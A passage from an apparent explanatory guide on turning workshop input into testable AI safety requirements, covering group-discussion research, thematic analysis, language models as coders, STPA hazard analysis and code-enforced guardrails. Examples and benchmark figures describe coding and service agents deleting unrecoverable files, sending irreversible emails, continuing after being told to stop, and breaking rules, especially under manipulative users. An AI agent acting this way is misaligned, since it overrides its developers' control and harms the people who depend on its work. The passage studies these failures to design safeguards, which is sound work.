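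They readily named possible problems, and some of the effects they described do not appear in current lists of AI harms. In the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), Fringi said that some issues "didn't seem to have been considered" by the developers. This is Fringi's impression. A firmer test would be to give developers the same task and compare the two lists.

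Participants found it daunting to work out how to measure these effects, but step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. Participants also felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system, and asked for a third option for effects that fit neither verdict.

This pattern can help organisers decide whom to invite. Naming a possible harm requires knowing the lives of the people a system will affect, and writing an acceptance criterion requires knowing how to measure or test for that harm. A parent might say that the recipe assistant frightens children by calling safe food dangerous. Someone else will probably have to decide how many false warnings in 1,000 answers are too many, and the parent should then say whether that limit reflects her concern.

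Di Campli San Vito also suggested that vetting by a diverse group makes an application "much safer and more reliable" than software a company builds in a hurry. That may be true, but the workshops were about how to support an audit, so they cannot establish it.

### Ideas that people write alone

People with useful knowledge may contribute less in a conversation than they would on paper. To study this, psychologists compare a group that talks with a "nominal" group, in which the same number of people work alone and the researchers merge their lists, counting duplicates once. In the first such comparison, in 1958, four people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four people talking. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups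 of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then tested whether people in a group produce fewer ideas because they fear criticism, leave the work to others or have to wait for a turn to speak. Waiting explained most of the gap between groups that talked and nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled afterwards. Fear of judgement reduced the output of people working alone, but it did not convincingly explain the gap. If that holds in a safety workshop, ten minutes of silent writing should increase the number of ideas more than an instruction not to criticise.

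The evidence on quality was weaker. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up quality scores, but a longer list almost automatically gets a higher total. Other measures, such as average quality, showed no consistent pattern. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, a later review, states more firmly that talking groups also produce fewer good ideas.

These experiments used topics that anyone could make suggestions about. In the first of Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen had 15 minutes to propose ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. A hazard, by contrast, can depend on two facts that different people know, as it did on the Mars Polar Lander. Merging those people's lists would put both facts in one list, but someone would still have to connect them.

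### Facts that only one person knows

Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, so discussion may not produce such connections. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. In one version of the experiment, each student read only two of A's good points, but all four of B's good points and just one of B's four bad points. Together, the four students had all the information they needed to work out that A was the best candidate, but they tended to choose whoever most of them had preferred before the discussion.

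Probability explains part of this. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. A fact that only one person knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, because it is missed only if all four fail to mention it. Stasser and Titus add that people are also biased toward mentioning facts that support what they already prefer. If everyone at the recipe company believes that the filter works, and only one engineer knows that the ingredient lists are incomplete, both biases make that fact less likely to come up.

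More discussion will not necessarily help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed, not on how much they went over facts they all knew.

The only lawyer in a workshop knows that she is the only lawyer, which should help her recognise what the others don't know. The students in these experiments had no such clue, because the researchers divided the facts among people with apparently similar backgrounds. But an engineer in a workshop may not realise that nobody else has heard about a change to the filter. The conditions of a typical workshop also seem unfavourable. *Shared Information Bias*, a chapter in a university textbook, explains that the bias is stronger when people want to reach a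 conclusion, for example because time is short, and when a task calls for judgement and has no clearly correct answer.

Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, compared free discussion with an advocacy procedure, in which members argue for particular options. Groups using the advocacy procedure brought up more information, both shared and unshared. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of research on how groups share information, reports that people mention more of what only they know if they try to recall relevant information before the meeting. Organisers of a safety workshop could ask each participant beforehand to write down three facts about the product that the others may not know.

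Including some participants who know each other may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence. When each person had different clues, groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did better. Organisers who recruit only strangers to avoid office politics, as Govers and colleagues did, may therefore make it harder to bring out knowledge that only one participant has.

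### Rank, employer and vocabulary

Some people keep quiet because of who else is in the room. Diehl and Stroebe describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told some participants that everyone else in their group had experience with this kind of session. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that participants may simply have considered their own ideas unnecessary. Either way, introductions that include job titles and years of service could lead some participants to contribute less. But participants need to know who the allergist is to ask her questions, so organisers might leave introductions until after the silent writing.

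Status also affects what people mention. Members whom the group already considers capable more readily bring up facts that only they know. Someone with low status can gain respect by repeating what everyone knows, and may only later risk saying something new. This is bad for safety if a junior engineer is the one who noticed a fault.

An employer can silence people of any rank. An engineer may not want to describe a flaw in front of the manager who approved the release, and an employee of the model developer may have signed an agreement that forbids it. Govers and colleagues cite a review which found that such agreements generally hide how companies carry out red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Companies also often control who is invited.

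Technical vocabulary causes a less visible problem, because people rarely say so when they don't understand a word. Jakesch and colleagues tested their definitions in four pilot studies with 320 people in total. They replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good" because participants did not understand the original terms well. They also wrote "human autonomy" so that nobody would think of self-driving cars. Workshops rarely have time for pilots on that scale, but an organiser can test the briefing on two or three people from outside the company.

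Some remedies have more evidence behind them than others. In another experiment that Diehl and Stroebe discuss, groups produced more ideas when members spoke in a fixed order and had to say "pass" if they had nothing to add. A workshop can easily copy this procedure, but being called on in front of a manager may not make an engineer more candid. Separate sessions for managers and staff, anonymous notes and an outside facilitator are sensible responses to differences in power, but the experiments described here did not test them.

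### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting a varied group takes time and money, so some researchers have proposed asking a language model to answer as a patient, a teacher or a junior engineer would. This avoids the need to arrange childcare and the risk of distressing participants by having them recall bad experiences. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed such proposals in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* and found that lower costs and more diverse data were among the main motives. They object that replacing people conflicts with the values behind involving them, which are representation, inclusion and understanding. Even if a model's remarks matched those of real parents exactly, no parent would gain any influence over the product.

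In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared four models with real people, using 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. When a model answered as a member of a group, its responses often resembled what outsiders say about the group more than what members say about themselves. The responses were also less varied than those of real people, which is a particular drawback in a search for hazards, where the unusual answer may be the valuable one. The questions were not about the dangers of a product, and the models tested are now old, so newer ones might do better or fail differently.

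Like the role-players who discussed the Salieri chatbot, even a better model could not reveal a change that nobody wrote down. Govers and colleagues also argue that teams need to take an active part in assessing a product to understand its effects and feel responsible for them.

Wang and colleagues see more promise in using models to supplement human participants, for example in pilot studies. The recipe company could try its questions on a simulated parent, fix the confusing ones and then ask real parents.

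## How does thematic analysis turn discussion into findings?

After a workshop, the organisers have recordings, sticky notes and perhaps a few sketches. Two hours of conversation produce roughly 15,000 words of transcript or more, which an engineering team cannot use as it stands. Thematic analysis is a common way to reduce this material to a few findings. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published the best-known account in 2006. However, researchers use the term "thematic analysis" for several methods, which differ in what counts as a finding and how a reader can check it.

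### From transcript to themes

*Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Joy, Braun and Clarke, 2023) divides the analysis into six phases, illustrated with Eileen Joy's doctoral research on child protection in New Zealand. Joy analysed five policy documents and interviews with 24 social workers.

The analyst begins with familiarisation, reading or listening to all the material and noting anything of interest. She then codes the material by going through it again and attaching a short label to each passage that bears on the research question. Each code captures one idea, so a passage with two relevant ideas gets two codes. Some codes closely follow the speaker's words, such as "Māori as hard to reach", which Joy used for passages that openly described Māori this way. Others record the analyst's interpretation. Joy used "brown-washing" where she judged that a text included Māori words and concepts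 only as a token gesture.

In the third phase, the analyst groups codes into provisional themes, each with a central idea. In the fourth, she returns to the data to check whether each theme is convincing, and often has to rebuild or drop some. In the fifth, she defines and names the themes, and in the sixth, she writes the report.

Analysts rarely go through the phases in order. Joy first coded with software and produced so many codes that she felt overwhelmed. She quickly sorted them into a hierarchy, which made other connections hard to see. After a break, she coded the material again by hand. By then she had replaced part of her theoretical framework, so some codes that had seemed relevant no longer were. She found different things in the same interviews because she was asking a somewhat different question.

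### Four remarks about a coding agent

In this fictional example, a company makes a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a computer. Four of its developers, who also use the agent in their own work, make these remarks in a workshop, and an analyst codes them.

| Developer | Remark | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "I let it edit files all day, because I can see every change and take it back." | Undo makes edits acceptable; changes are visible |
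| Ben | "It deleted a folder of test results that we had no copy of. Nobody noticed until Friday." | Loss without a backup; damage discovered late |
| Chloe | "It asks me before every command, even listing files, so I stopped reading. I just press yes." | Harmless commands get the same prompt; routine prompts go unread |
| Dan | "Once it has emailed a customer, that's it. I want to read that one before it goes." | Sending is final; check before acting |

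The analyst might develop the theme "irreversible actions need different treatment from reversible ones". Ana gives the agent a lot of freedom because she can undo its edits. Ben's team could not recover the folder, and Dan cannot recall an email. Chloe's complaint also fits, because the agent asks for approval the same way whether a command is harmless or impossible to undo. None of the four used the word "irreversible", and the analyst supplied the idea that connects their remarks.

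Another analyst could read the same remarks and arrive at the theme "people can control the agent only if they notice what it is doing". This theme also accounts for all four remarks, since Ana sees every change, Ben's team found out days later, Chloe no longer reads the prompts, and Dan wants to read the email first. The first analyst would attribute Ben's loss to the missing copy and the second to the delay in noticing, and a team would probably write different requirements from each explanation.

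Themes still have to be checked against the data. "Developers distrust the agent" would fail this check, because Ana lets the agent work all day and Chloe approves its commands without reading them.

### Three versions of the method

In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke distinguish three versions of thematic analysis: coding-reliability, codebook and reflexive. In the coding-reliability version, researchers settle early on a codebook that lists the codes, defines each one and explains when to apply it. At least two people then code the material independently, measure how often they agree and resolve the differences by discussion. A theme in this version is typically a summary of what participants said about a topic, often one the interviewer had asked about. For example, Braun and Clarke cite a study of patients with multiple sclerosis in which the two themes were things that helped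 and things that hindered talking to a doctor about stress.

For the coding agent, such a theme might be "approval prompts". It would group Chloe, who gets too many prompts, with Dan, who wants one before an email goes out. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions* describes such a summary as having a "shared topic but not shared meaning". It can still be useful, for example to a team that wants to collect every comment on its prompts.

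Codebook versions also use a structured list of codes, but researchers can usually refine it and add themes as they go, and they seldom treat agreement between coders as a measure of quality. The British National Centre for Social Research developed one of these versions, framework analysis, in the 1980s for studies of social policy. Several people can divide up the material and finish by a fixed date, and people with little research training can help. Braun and Clarke regard the codebook approach as a compromise between their own principles and practical demands. It would suit many company workshops, where the questions and the deadline are often fixed and an engineer may need to explain remarks to the analyst.

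Braun and Clarke's own version is reflexive thematic analysis. The analyst has no codebook and can rename, split or drop codes throughout. She develops themes at the end, each a pattern of shared meaning around a central idea, like the two themes about the coding agent. Her knowledge and outlook are part of the method, so she has to examine how they affect her reading.

Faas and colleagues analysed their workshops on checking test marks in this way. They coded directly from the video recordings to keep gestures and the layout of the sticky notes. Two researchers each coded the sessions they had led, and a third, who had led none, coded every session. Their four main themes became four requirements for the screen: people need to understand their role, understand the AI system, contribute something meaningful and have contact with others. Two of the three coders were work psychologists, and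 the researchers acknowledge that existing theory guided their analysis. A safety engineer watching the same videos might have paid more attention to how errors got past people. Both readings could be valid, but they would lead to different screens.

This is also why agreement between coders is a test of quality in the coding-reliability version but not in the reflexive one. A codebook is supposed to work like a measuring instrument. If two trained people disagree about whether a passage mentions approval prompts, the definition is probably vague or one of them has made a mistake, and the team can correct it. But the analysts who developed different themes about the coding agent did not make a mistake, and if they had agreed, it might only have been because they shared the same assumptions. Braun and Clarke therefore consider measures of agreement meaningless in reflexive analysis and look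 for close engagement with the data and careful interpretation.

Those qualities are harder for an outsider to check. A manager deciding whether to pay for a safeguard may reasonably want more than the analyst's assurance that she thought carefully about the transcripts. The analyst can help by publishing the passages that support each theme, any that don't fit it, and the other themes she considered.

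### What agreement between coders measures

Coders who label passages at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders mark which of the same 100 passages mention an irreversible action. Both mark the same 30 passages, both leave another 50 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder marked 40 passages. If they had each marked 40% of the passages independently and at random, the probability that both would mark a given passage is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the probability that both would leave it unmarked is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

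A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally treat 0.8 or above as reliable. Teams often reach this level only after revising the codebook. In one study that Braun and Clarke describe, two researchers coded the interviews, discussed their differences, revised the definitions and coded everything again. Their final kappa was 0.82.

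Kappa can also be low when a code is rare, even if the coders agree on nearly everything. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, both coders mark the same two, neither marks 92, and each marks three that the other does not. They agree on 94 passages, but chance agreement is now 0.905 and kappa is only about 0.37. A team that automatically drops codes with a low kappa could therefore lose a serious concern that came up only a few times, so someone should read the passages on which the coders disagreed before a code is dropped.

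A high kappa shows that two people applied the labels consistently. As Braun and Clarke point out, this may mean only that they were trained to code in the same way. Coders who share a blind spot can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Even if they label every passage correctly, kappa measures nothing about the concern itself. They may agree that Chloe says she approves commands without reading them, but the transcript can't establish whether she does or whether this has ever caused damage.

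### Reflexive analysis with a claim of saturation

Published studies sometimes mix the versions of thematic analysis. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) used reflexive thematic analysis to study trust and safety, the work of protecting people from abuse online. The researchers, most of them at Google, met 43 experts in five six-hour workshops. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. The material consisted of transcripts, 252 cards and short stories that participants wrote, and a video of about half an hour with highlights from each workshop.

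Four researchers coded the text and video independently and met regularly to compare their interpretations. They did not calculate agreement between coders, which is consistent with reflexive thematic analysis. They aimed for consensus, although Braun and Clarke do not regard consensus as a sign of good coding. They also write that they continued until they reached "theoretical saturation".

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to combining reflexive analysis with claims of saturation. Theoretical saturation comes from grounded theory, a different method in which researchers analyse data as they collect them and use the results to decide whom to approach next. They stop once they can fully explain the categories in their theory and how these relate. Many researchers now use "saturation" more loosely, as Rao and colleagues did when they stopped because nothing new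 was coming up. This makes sense if the themes are already in the transcripts, because a careful search will eventually find them all. But if the analyst creates themes by interpreting the material, another reading can always produce more, as happened with the coding agent. On this view, deciding when to stop is a judgement about what the analysis is for.

According to Braun and Clarke, researchers who know of these objections sometimes claim saturation anyway because a reviewer asks for it or a journal's checklist includes it. Whatever the reason in this case, the themes do not depend on the claim, and it would be weak evidence that the experts had named every danger.

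Braun and Clarke also warn that saturation is almost inevitable if the themes come from the questions. Kelley and colleagues' main theme is that generative AI empowers both attackers and defenders. But they asked participants to discuss how attackers might use the technology and then to write an optimistic story about using it to reduce harm, so the experts would have talked about both sides whatever they thought. These tasks probably had less influence on the experts' more specific observations, such as that one scammer can now supervise many chatbots, each messaging a different victim. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have influenced what participants said, but believe that open discussion and the experts' established opinions counteracted this. They also caution against treating the findings as representative, because they held only one workshop in each field.

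### Language models as coders

A few researchers can read the transcripts of five workshops, but a large survey with open questions may produce thousands of short answers. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse answers from 860 developers at Microsoft about where they most wanted AI to help in their work and what they did not want it to handle.

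Three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each went through all the answers about one kind of work, such as infrastructure. Each proposed themes and listed the participants whose answers supported them. GPT-5.2 then merged the three lists. Two researchers compared every proposed theme with the answers cited for it and split, merged, removed or added themes until they agreed on a codebook. The three models then used it to code every answer, writing a reason before assigning each code. A code counted if at least two models assigned it.

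The models received each developer's answers to both questions together, which prevented some misunderstandings. For example, one developer wanted AI to help with "everything" in a category that included documentation and communication, but their other answer ruled out using it to communicate with coworkers.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works with more than two coders. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the themes, with a mean of 0.94. The study's online supplement, *Developer AI Survey*, gives different main figures of 989 responses and an alpha of 0.911. The alpha values measure how closely the models agreed with one another. Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from different companies to make shared errors less likely, but two researchers checked only a sample of the final coding, so high agreement does not show that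 people would have coded the answers the same way.

Choudhuri and colleagues say they followed reflexive analysis, but they used a fixed codebook and measured agreement, which belong to the coding-reliability version. They acknowledge the tension and defend their approach by explaining that they used models to find patterns and decided for themselves what the patterns meant. Braun and Clarke would probably reject this division, because they think an analyst cannot find a pattern without interpreting the data. Still, the paper makes clear who did what, which many studies that mix versions do not.

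One rule for merging themes would need to change in a search for hazards. If only one model had proposed a theme, GPT-5.2 was to drop it unless at least three participants supported it. This is sensible when a company is deciding which tools to build. But if only Ben had reported a deleted folder, and only one model had made it a theme, the rule would have removed his warning. The researchers could have restored it if they had come across his answer.

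The codebook in the supplement includes a concern close to those in the coding-agent example, "No Autonomous Execution, Merging/Deploying, or Agentic Control", which all three models had proposed independently. It separates what the AI does on its own from what a person approves, whereas the analyst in the example separated what people can undo from what they cannot. An agent that edits a file without asking would raise the codebook's concern but perhaps not the analyst's, since people may be able to undo the edit.

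*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with five human coders. Each separately developed codes and themes for 903 answers from a survey of doctoral students in Europe. The study used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two coders group the same answers. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones about 0. The model's agreement with the people was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, compared with 0.68 among the people. The model therefore came fairly close to a human coder on codes but did less well on themes. Its agreement with itself was higher, at 0.76, but a model can repeat the same misreading. The results varied widely between survey questions.

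Models seem to do better when people supply the codebook. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 models on 150 fictional refugee statements about needs that aid had not met. Several models matched experienced human coders, but models varied in how well they recognised indirectly expressed needs and concerns about discrimination and physical safety. A model that is weak in these areas could easily overlook a near miss that a developer mentions as a joke. A language model wrote the statements, and real interviews can be messier, so the results may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Some of the researchers work for an organisation that has built a coding tool of this kind, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

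Marston and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with medical education interviews. When GPT-4 created its own codes, the researchers judged 42% of them unreasonable. The better results for GPT-5.4 suggest that newer models have improved, although the two studies used different data and measures. In the earlier experiment, models applying a codebook also sometimes confused hypothetical events with ones that people had experienced. This error would be particularly troublesome in safety work, where a company would want to know whether its agent deleted a folder or a developer only worried that it might. A person should therefore check at least the passages that describe harm.

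### What a theme supports

The coding-agent company could conclude from the theme about irreversible actions that some of its developers worry about actions they cannot undo. It would also learn that these developers decide how much freedom to give the agent partly by asking whether they could reverse what it does. This reasoning may be the more useful finding, because it explains why the same person accepts hundreds of edits but objects to one email.

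The company could not learn how common the worry is by counting the remarks. Choudhuri and colleagues report that 45.9% of respondents wanted help keeping documentation up to date. That is about 72 of the 157 people who gave a substantive answer about documentation and similar work, but less than 14% of the 532 who completed that part of the survey. Neither percentage shows how many developers want this help, because people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind, and someone who wrote about meetings may also want better documentation.

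The theme doesn't measure risk either. Ben's folder may be the only one the agent deleted all year, or the agent may have deleted others that nobody missed. To find out, the company would have to check the agent's command logs and work out which deleted files had no copy.

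## How does a theme become a requirement that can be tested?

The company with the coding agent now has a theme, "irreversible actions need different treatment from reversible ones". Its engineers cannot build this until they know which actions count as irreversible, how the agent should treat them differently and how to check that it does. The four developers' remarks cover only part of this, so someone has to work out the rest by analysing the system and making decisions.

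### Why "the agent should be careful" fails

In requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, engineers work out what a system must do and write it down. A good requirement is feasible to build and clear enough that two engineers who read it would build much the same thing. It is traceable, so a reader can follow it back to the reason for it and forward to the code and the test. It is also verifiable, so someone with a record of what the system did can show whether the system complied.

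"The agent should be careful" is neither clear nor verifiable. One engineer might call an agent careful if it asks before every command, as Chloe's does, and another if it refuses to delete anything. No test could settle who is right, because the requirement doesn't describe any behaviour that would count as careless. The requirement is also hard to trace, since it could be a response to Ben's folder, Dan's email or neither.

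Requirements this vague are common in published research. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of AI agents. In 49, the agent received no safety or security requirement, and the designers apparently expected it to follow common sense. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven stated rules specific enough to check the agent's actions against, and the remaining five were unclear.

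One benchmark required the agent to decline questions about private information but did not define "private". It contained two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer was worth pursuing, and required the agent to answer one and refuse the other, so no single rule could fit both. Benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to study, so companies may write better requirements for their own products, but a workshop that produces only "protect private information" would still leave its engineers without a definition of "private".

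### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is one way to turn a worry into a precise requirement. Bow-tie diagrams, which place one dangerous event between its causes and its consequences, are another. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI and describes its four steps.

The analysts begin by listing losses of things that people value. For the coding agent, these might be the loss of work that nobody can recreate and the loss of customers' trust. The analysts then draw a boundary around the parts that the company can control, such as the agent, the program that runs its commands and the approval screen, but not a customer's inbox. They look for hazards within this boundary, such as an action that nobody can undo going ahead without a decision by someone who knows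 what it will do. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting with two to six hazards and no more than ten losses.

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller sends commands to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. The developer controls the agent through instructions and approvals, and the agent controls the files. These roles can shift. *From Silos to Systems* includes the case of a system that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies. The system is an aid if doctors may ignore the alarm, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Similarly, Chloe is supposed to control the agent, but the agent makes the decisions if she approves everything.

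The analysts then go through each command in the diagram and ask when it would be dangerous. STPA has four prompts for this.

| How a command can be unsafe | In the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes a folder that has no copy |
| The controller fails to give it | The agent doesn't ask Dan before it emails a customer |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old files before the backup has finished |
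| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps deleting after the developer presses stop |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could happen. The agent may have deleted Ben's folder because it had no information on whether a copy existed, or because it treated the test results as temporary files. The approval step can also fail, because Chloe has seen hundreds of harmless prompts and assumes the next one is harmless too. Having the agent ask before every irreversible action, as the theme suggests, may therefore not be enough. The analysts then derive a constraint on the system from each scenario, and these constraints are the safety requirements.

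STPA doesn't rank hazards by likelihood. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an older method, analysts list how each part can fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores. An unprecedented danger can easily score low under that method, but in STPA it stays in the analysis until somebody decides to remove it.

### Trying STPA on AI systems

There is little evidence on whether AI developers can carry out such an analysis themselves. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. Only two were engineers. The interviewer introduced STPA in about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then discussed STPA with them for ten minutes. The participants talked through how they would apply it to a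 system they knew, but did not carry out an analysis.

The practitioners liked the method's structure, its four prompts and the way it starts from losses. They found it difficult to decide where an AI system ends, and doubted that the method would work for a language model with no specific intended use. A product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The interviews left too little time for useful feedback on the last step, which produces the requirements. The study therefore doesn't show that practitioners could use the method, although they found the idea attractive.

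In the later studies, the researchers did the analysis. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, examined text-to-image tools. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then applied STPA to three parts of the process: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and an artist's use of the finished tool. Analysing each part took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews.

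In its account of the same case, *From Silos to Systems* lists 47 unsafe control actions across the three parts. Many were not faults in the model. For example, the safety team might deliver its filter requirements late, and the product team would then launch with settings meant for another use. In a workshop, a developer might mention this only as a complaint about deadlines, and an analyst could easily file it under "time pressure". An analyst using STPA would trace how the missed deadline could lead to a harmful image.

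Many companies could probably divide the work this way, with participants supplying the facts and a trained analyst deriving the requirements. But the result depends on the analyst, and Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They checked the hazards they identified against published research and with experts, but did not test whether a product built to the resulting requirements caused less harm. None of their three cases involved an AI agent like the one in the example.

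### From hazard to acceptance criterion

The coding-agent company could now write the following.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An action nobody can undo goes ahead without a decision by someone who knows what it will do |
| Requirement | The agent must not carry out an irreversible action until a developer has approved that particular action |
| Safeguard | A program between the model and the computer checks every command. It moves deleted files to a store for 30 days, holds emails until a developer releases them and blocks commands it does not recognise |
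| Acceptance criterion | In 300 varied test tasks that give the agent a reason to delete or send something, no irreversible action goes ahead without approval, and testers can restore every deleted file |

The safeguard makes deletions reversible, so nobody has to approve them. If the requirement had been "ask before deleting", the engineers might have added another prompt for Chloe to ignore. Her remark leads to a second requirement, that the agent must not ask for approval of actions it can undo. To test whether this helps, the company could plant a few harmful requests among the remaining prompts and count how many the developers reject.

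The workshop did not settle what counts as irreversible. The 30-day period is an engineer's guess, and its length matters because Ben's team did not notice the missing folder until Friday. If the store emptied every night, the deletion would nominally be reversible, but the test results would be gone before the team noticed. Whether people can undo an action depends partly on how soon they notice it, which was the other analyst's theme. Some actions are harder to classify, such as the agent publishing a file that contains a password. A developer can take the file down but cannot know who has already copied it.

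The remarks also leave open who should approve an action. The developer running the agent may not know that another team needs the folder. Nobody said whether an agent that needs approval at night should wait hours for it or skip the task, or how many prompts a day people will read before they start approving them unread. None of the four suggested a tolerable failure rate.

The company can investigate some of these questions, for example by checking how long people usually take to notice a missing file. Others are decisions about how much risk to accept. Either way, it should record who decided and why, or someone may later assume that the 30 days came from the workshop.

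### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent passes all 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be even lower at a higher failure rate. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

If the company's agents attempt 1,000 such actions a month, a bound of 1% still allows for about ten failures a month. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 5,000 test answers in the recipe app would give a bound of about 0.06% if none failed.

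The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers write ten tasks and run each 30 times, and the agent handles a given task much the same way each time, the 300 runs are worth little more than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure give a bound of 26%. The bound also doesn't hold if the engineers find a fault, fix it and repeat the same 300 tasks until the agent passes, because they have then fitted the safeguard to the test.

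Even with independent trials, the result applies only to cases like those tested. If every task involved deleting a file or sending an email, the company can't use the result to judge an agent that shuts down a server. The result also doesn't cover a user who tries to trick the agent, unless the testers tried that too. The test tasks should therefore come from the scenarios in the hazard analysis and from the company's own logs, including rare cases.

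### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The easiest safeguard would be to add the requirement to the agent's prompt, the written instructions the model receives, and rely on the model to follow it. Hong and colleagues compared this with what they call symbolic guardrails, ordinary program code that checks an action and blocks it if it breaks a rule. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking.

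The researchers first examined how many requirements code could enforce. They took the rules for an airline agent and an in-car voice assistant from existing benchmarks, but had to create rules for an assistant that handles medical records, partly with an automated STPA tool. The tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements, which they reduced to 38 by taking a random 4% sample, merging requirements and sampling again. A company could not reasonably pick its safety requirements at random, so someone there would have to read the candidates and choose.

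Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 relevant requirements across the three products, and nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks. Code could enforce a larger share of the two existing sets of rules (59 of 69) than of the medical rules, which language models had written (34 of 57).

The researchers then ran the agents with the rules in the prompt, both with and without enforcement in code. A language model simulated the user.

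| Test | Model | Runs that broke a rule without enforcement | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

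In another version of the medical tests, the agent had only general-purpose tools for sending requests to the records system. It broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with a manipulative user.

With enforcement, no run broke any of the rules that the researchers had put into code, because the code blocks the same actions that would count as violations. This result doesn't show that the rules were right, as the plane on the wet runway illustrates.

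The figures without enforcement may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also counted a run as unsafe if the agent could not supply information that the check needed, such as the customer's identity, even if the action might have been allowed. Newer models will probably break fewer rules, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. But a company that needs to rule out an action altogether would still have reason to enforce that rule in code where it can.

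Developers who worry that safeguards will get in the way may find the results for completed tasks more useful. Enforcement did not make the agents less successful in any test. The gains for the airline agent could easily be due to chance, but those for the in-car assistant and the medical agent in the table were statistically clear. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try a safer way to complete the task.

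Code could not enforce requirements about tone, invented facts or keeping a conversation in a set order, or rules that need common sense. For example, the airline agent was not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked. Engineers could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get nothing. The new rule is easier to test but has a slightly different meaning, so whoever raised the original concern should see it before the company adopts it.

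### Why narrow products are easier

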